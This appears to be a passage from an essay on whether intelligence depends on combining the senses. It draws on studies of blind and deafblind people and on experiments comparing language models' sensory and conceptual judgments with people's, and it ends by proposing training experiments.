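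Locke was mostly wrong. Adults born blind know that orange is more like red than like blue. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity in meaning of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. People born blind also understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour (National Eye Institute, 2021, summarising *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021).

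Their knowledge has gaps, especially about colour. In the 2019 experiment, 20 people born blind sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into groups, by one aspect of appearance at a time. The researchers measured the correlation between these groups and sighted people's, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

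This is surprising, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted people largely agreed on how to describe the animals' colours, but much less on how to describe their shapes. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. This doesn't help with colour, since even close relatives like polar bears and grizzly bears can differ in colour.

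It also misses finer distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found the same kind of inference with manufactured objects. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups guessed higher numbers when bright colours help an object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those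 of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. Sight therefore adds something, but knowing what objects are for lets blind people come fairly close to sighted people's answers.

Brain scans suggest that knowledge and perception of colour are partly separate. *A Brain-inspired Computational Model for Human-like Concept Learning* (Wang and Zeng, 2024) describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people both represented the colours of objects in the same part of the temporal lobe, but only sighted people also represented them in an area used to perceive colour.

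None of these experiments found a gap in reasoning. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that people born blind may even be better than sighted people at understanding grammatically difficult sentences, perhaps because their visual cortex helps to process language. People can learn to think clearly without sight, though they apparently need it to learn the colour of a hippo unless someone tells them.

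### People who can neither see nor hear

People born blind still combine hearing with touch, so deafblind people are a better test of whether intelligence depends on combining the senses. The best-known is the American writer Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. She learned English from a teacher who spelled words into her hand, earned a degree from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote several books. But she is a single case, and she could see and hear before her illness.

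DeafBlind people have also created a language. According to *From Contact to Conversation*, DeafBlind people in Seattle used to rely on interpreters at meetings, even to talk to one another, and each typically needed two or three helpers. In 2007 some of them began to communicate directly by touch, and a new language, protactile, emerged. People who can't see where someone is pointing have to direct each other's attention through touch, and *The Grammatical Incorporation of Demonstratives in an Emerging Tactile Language* analyses how protactile's grammar is developing ways to do what "this" and "that" do in English.

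Protactile is good evidence that a language doesn't have to be seen or heard. It is weaker evidence about learning, because its creators already had a language, which they used through the interpreters.

People born deafblind would tell us the most about learning, but the evidence on them is poor. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* describes the barriers they face in learning a language and notes that most retain some sight or hearing. *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals* adds that the causes of deafblindness vary widely and that nobody knows how the brain organises itself when both sight and hearing are missing. If a child born deafblind is slow to learn a language, the reason may be the missing senses, the condition that caused the deafblindness, or a lack of people who know how to talk by touch.

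Someone with no sight or hearing still has touch, smell, taste and balance. When they feel a cup, they combine the pressure on their skin with the positions of their fingers. Evidence from people can therefore show that no particular sense is essential for intelligence, but it can't show that intelligence can develop without combining senses, because nobody grows up with only one. A language model trained on text alone is the closest example of a learner with no senses.

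### What language models learn about sights, sounds and tastes

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli are. The six modalities cover only three senses, because several are aspects of hearing. Each prompt described the task, gave three examples of people's ratings and asked for a rating of a new pair. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and compared the averages with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli.

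| What the models compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| 16 consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sound of 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The three highest scores are less impressive than they look, because pitch, loudness and colour can all be written as numbers. The models received each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. Pure red is 255, 0, 0. One common orange is 255, 165, 0, and one purple is 160, 32, 240. The differences between red and orange add up to 165, and those between red and purple add up to 367. A program could therefore place red closer to orange by subtraction alone, with no information about how colours look.

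Subtraction doesn't explain all the results, though. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models rated such pairs as more similar than pairs slightly closer together in pitch. The flavours, which included quinine and a salt substitute, aren't points on a scale. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because people don't agree closely about them either. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human raters into two halves, the correlation between the halves' average ratings was only 0.46.

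In another experiment, the models chose names for 330 colours in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue. GPT-4 separated the two blues in Russian, though it didn't put the boundary quite where Russian speakers do. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the model must have learned the distinction from how Russian speakers write.

### Which features of concepts text leaves out

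In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of words. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales measured qualities such as how exciting or pleasant a word is. The others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, such as smell (six scales), or by moving a given part of the body (five scales).

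People differ in their ratings, so the researchers compared each model with individual people. They tested whether the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's would be. The table shows how many comparisons found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons | Model did not fall short | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness and the like | 28 | 16 | 7 |
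| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The models did worst on movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at over 0.90 for how good or bad a word is, but at only 0.58 for how much it involves the feet and legs.

GPT-4's results complicate the conclusion in the title. In the earlier version, GPT-4 matched individual people on four senses: sight, touch, taste and the sense of the body's own state. It had never tasted anything, so it must have learned which things people taste from text, or possibly from pictures of food.

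Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 and Gemini benefited from training on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and a scale's relation to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure is 26%. Marjieh and colleagues looked for the same effect in their data and didn't find it. GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, so they attribute the gain to better training on text.

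Neither comparison is conclusive, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Researchers also describe GPT-4 inconsistently. Hauptman and colleagues say that the version they asked about colourful objects was trained only on text, but a version that accepts only text could still have been trained on images.

Newer models do better at rating words, but their associations with words still differ from people's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words.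 The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with people's, while the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97. The models listed more associated words and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models' answers were no closer to people's.

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on scales such as colour, taste and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.89, and larger models did better. The models evidently contain much of this information but don't produce it unprompted. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which extra training on some of people's sensory ratings made models' other ratings more accurate. Those models too may have contained more information than their first answers showed, though the extra training may also have added some.

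It isn't clear that intelligence depends on having human associations. GPT-5.4 can write programs and solve hard problems without the human association between "art" and awe. Some of the difference between its associations and people's may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which rewards informative answers over personal ones.

### Abstract reasoning in machines

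Machines that perceive poorly can still be good at mathematics, which suggests that a mind doesn't have to learn by combining the senses before it can do difficult abstract work. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model.

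These results suggest that a machine can become extremely good at mathematics without a child's experience of handling things, even while machines in general still do badly on some simple tests of sight and sound. They don't show what a machine can learn from text alone, because leading models also train on images, which may have helped them with geometry.

The comparison of two Qwen models in the previous section comes closer to isolating the effect of one sense. The model that processes sound did about as well on programming and science questions as the one that doesn't. If learning to combine sound with pictures improved abstract reasoning much, the model with sound should have done better.

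Mathematics may be a special case, however. When a problem has a definite answer, developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, whereas calming an upset customer has no such answer. Someone who thinks common sense comes from living in the world can therefore accept the Olympiad results and still expect machines to struggle with judgement. That position would be easier to test if its defenders said which desk jobs they expect machines to fail at.

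### Learning from other people's senses

A good reply to all the evidence from language models is that text already contains much of what people have learned through their senses. A model that has read that lemons are sour learned it from people who had tasted them. On this account, intelligence does depend on sensory experience, and language models get it indirectly, through what people have written.

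GPT-4 illustrated this in Hauptman and colleagues' experiment. When the researchers asked why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its answer began "Most I've seen". It had learned to give the kind of explanation that sighted people give.

The reply is probably right that the knowledge came from people who combined their senses, but that doesn't make human-level machines harder to build. If people have already written down the results, a developer only has to pay to train a machine on them. The source of the knowledge would be a serious obstacle only if machines needed something that people don't write down.

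Text does leave some things out. Hardly anyone describes what their torso does when they get out of a chair, which may be why the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment did worst on movement. LeCun's argument that text is too small a sample of experience is most convincing for such omissions. But people born blind also have to rely on what others choose to tell them about how things look, and they fill many of the gaps by inference. Models can partly make up for weak inference with the quantity of text they learn from. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives the correct colors for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink), facts that few people hear often enough to remember.

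*Language writ large* raises a different objection, that language models completely lack the ability to connect words to the things they refer to. A machine might describe a kettle perfectly but be unable to find one in a kitchen. This would limit a robot, but engineers may be able to fix it after the machine has learned from text. Omnimodal models add sight and sound to a language model, and how well this works suggests that words have some usable meaning for a model before it has seen what they refer to.

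### Experiments that could decide

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a sensible standard. If a model with sensory experience and one without it represent concepts indistinguishably, there is little reason to say the experience matters for those concepts. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest adding senses such as hearing and smell separately to see which ones improve a model's predictions of human behaviour.

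To find out whether the senses matter for intelligence, researchers would have to train models from scratch and control what each one learns from. They could train one model on text alone, one on the same text plus silent video, and one on the same text plus video with sound. All three would have the same design and number of parameters, and the researchers would test them on written problems as the amount of text grew. If the model with video and sound needed 2 trillion tokens of text to reach a score that the text-only model reached with 10 trillion, sensory experience would reduce the amount of text needed but not be necessary. If the text-only model stopped improving at a lower score however much text it was trained on, sensory experience would be necessary, at least for models of that design.

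This wouldn't show that *combining* the senses helped, since the extra video might be useful in itself. A fourth model could train on the same video with each soundtrack moved to a different clip. It would get as much sight and sound as the third model but couldn't learn anything from matching them. If the third model did better than the fourth, the improvement would have to come from the match between sight and sound.

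A last experiment could test whether text-only models reason well because their training text records what people saw and felt. Researchers would remove passages that describe colours, tastes, textures and movements from the training text and train one model on the rest. They would train a second model on text with the same number of passages removed at random. If the first model did worse at planning or mathematics, and not just at questions about sensory details, text-only models' reasoning would depend on these descriptions. The removal could never be complete, because people use sensory words for almost everything, as when they grasp an idea, see the point of an argument or find a remark sharp. A small difference between the models would therefore be hard to interpret.
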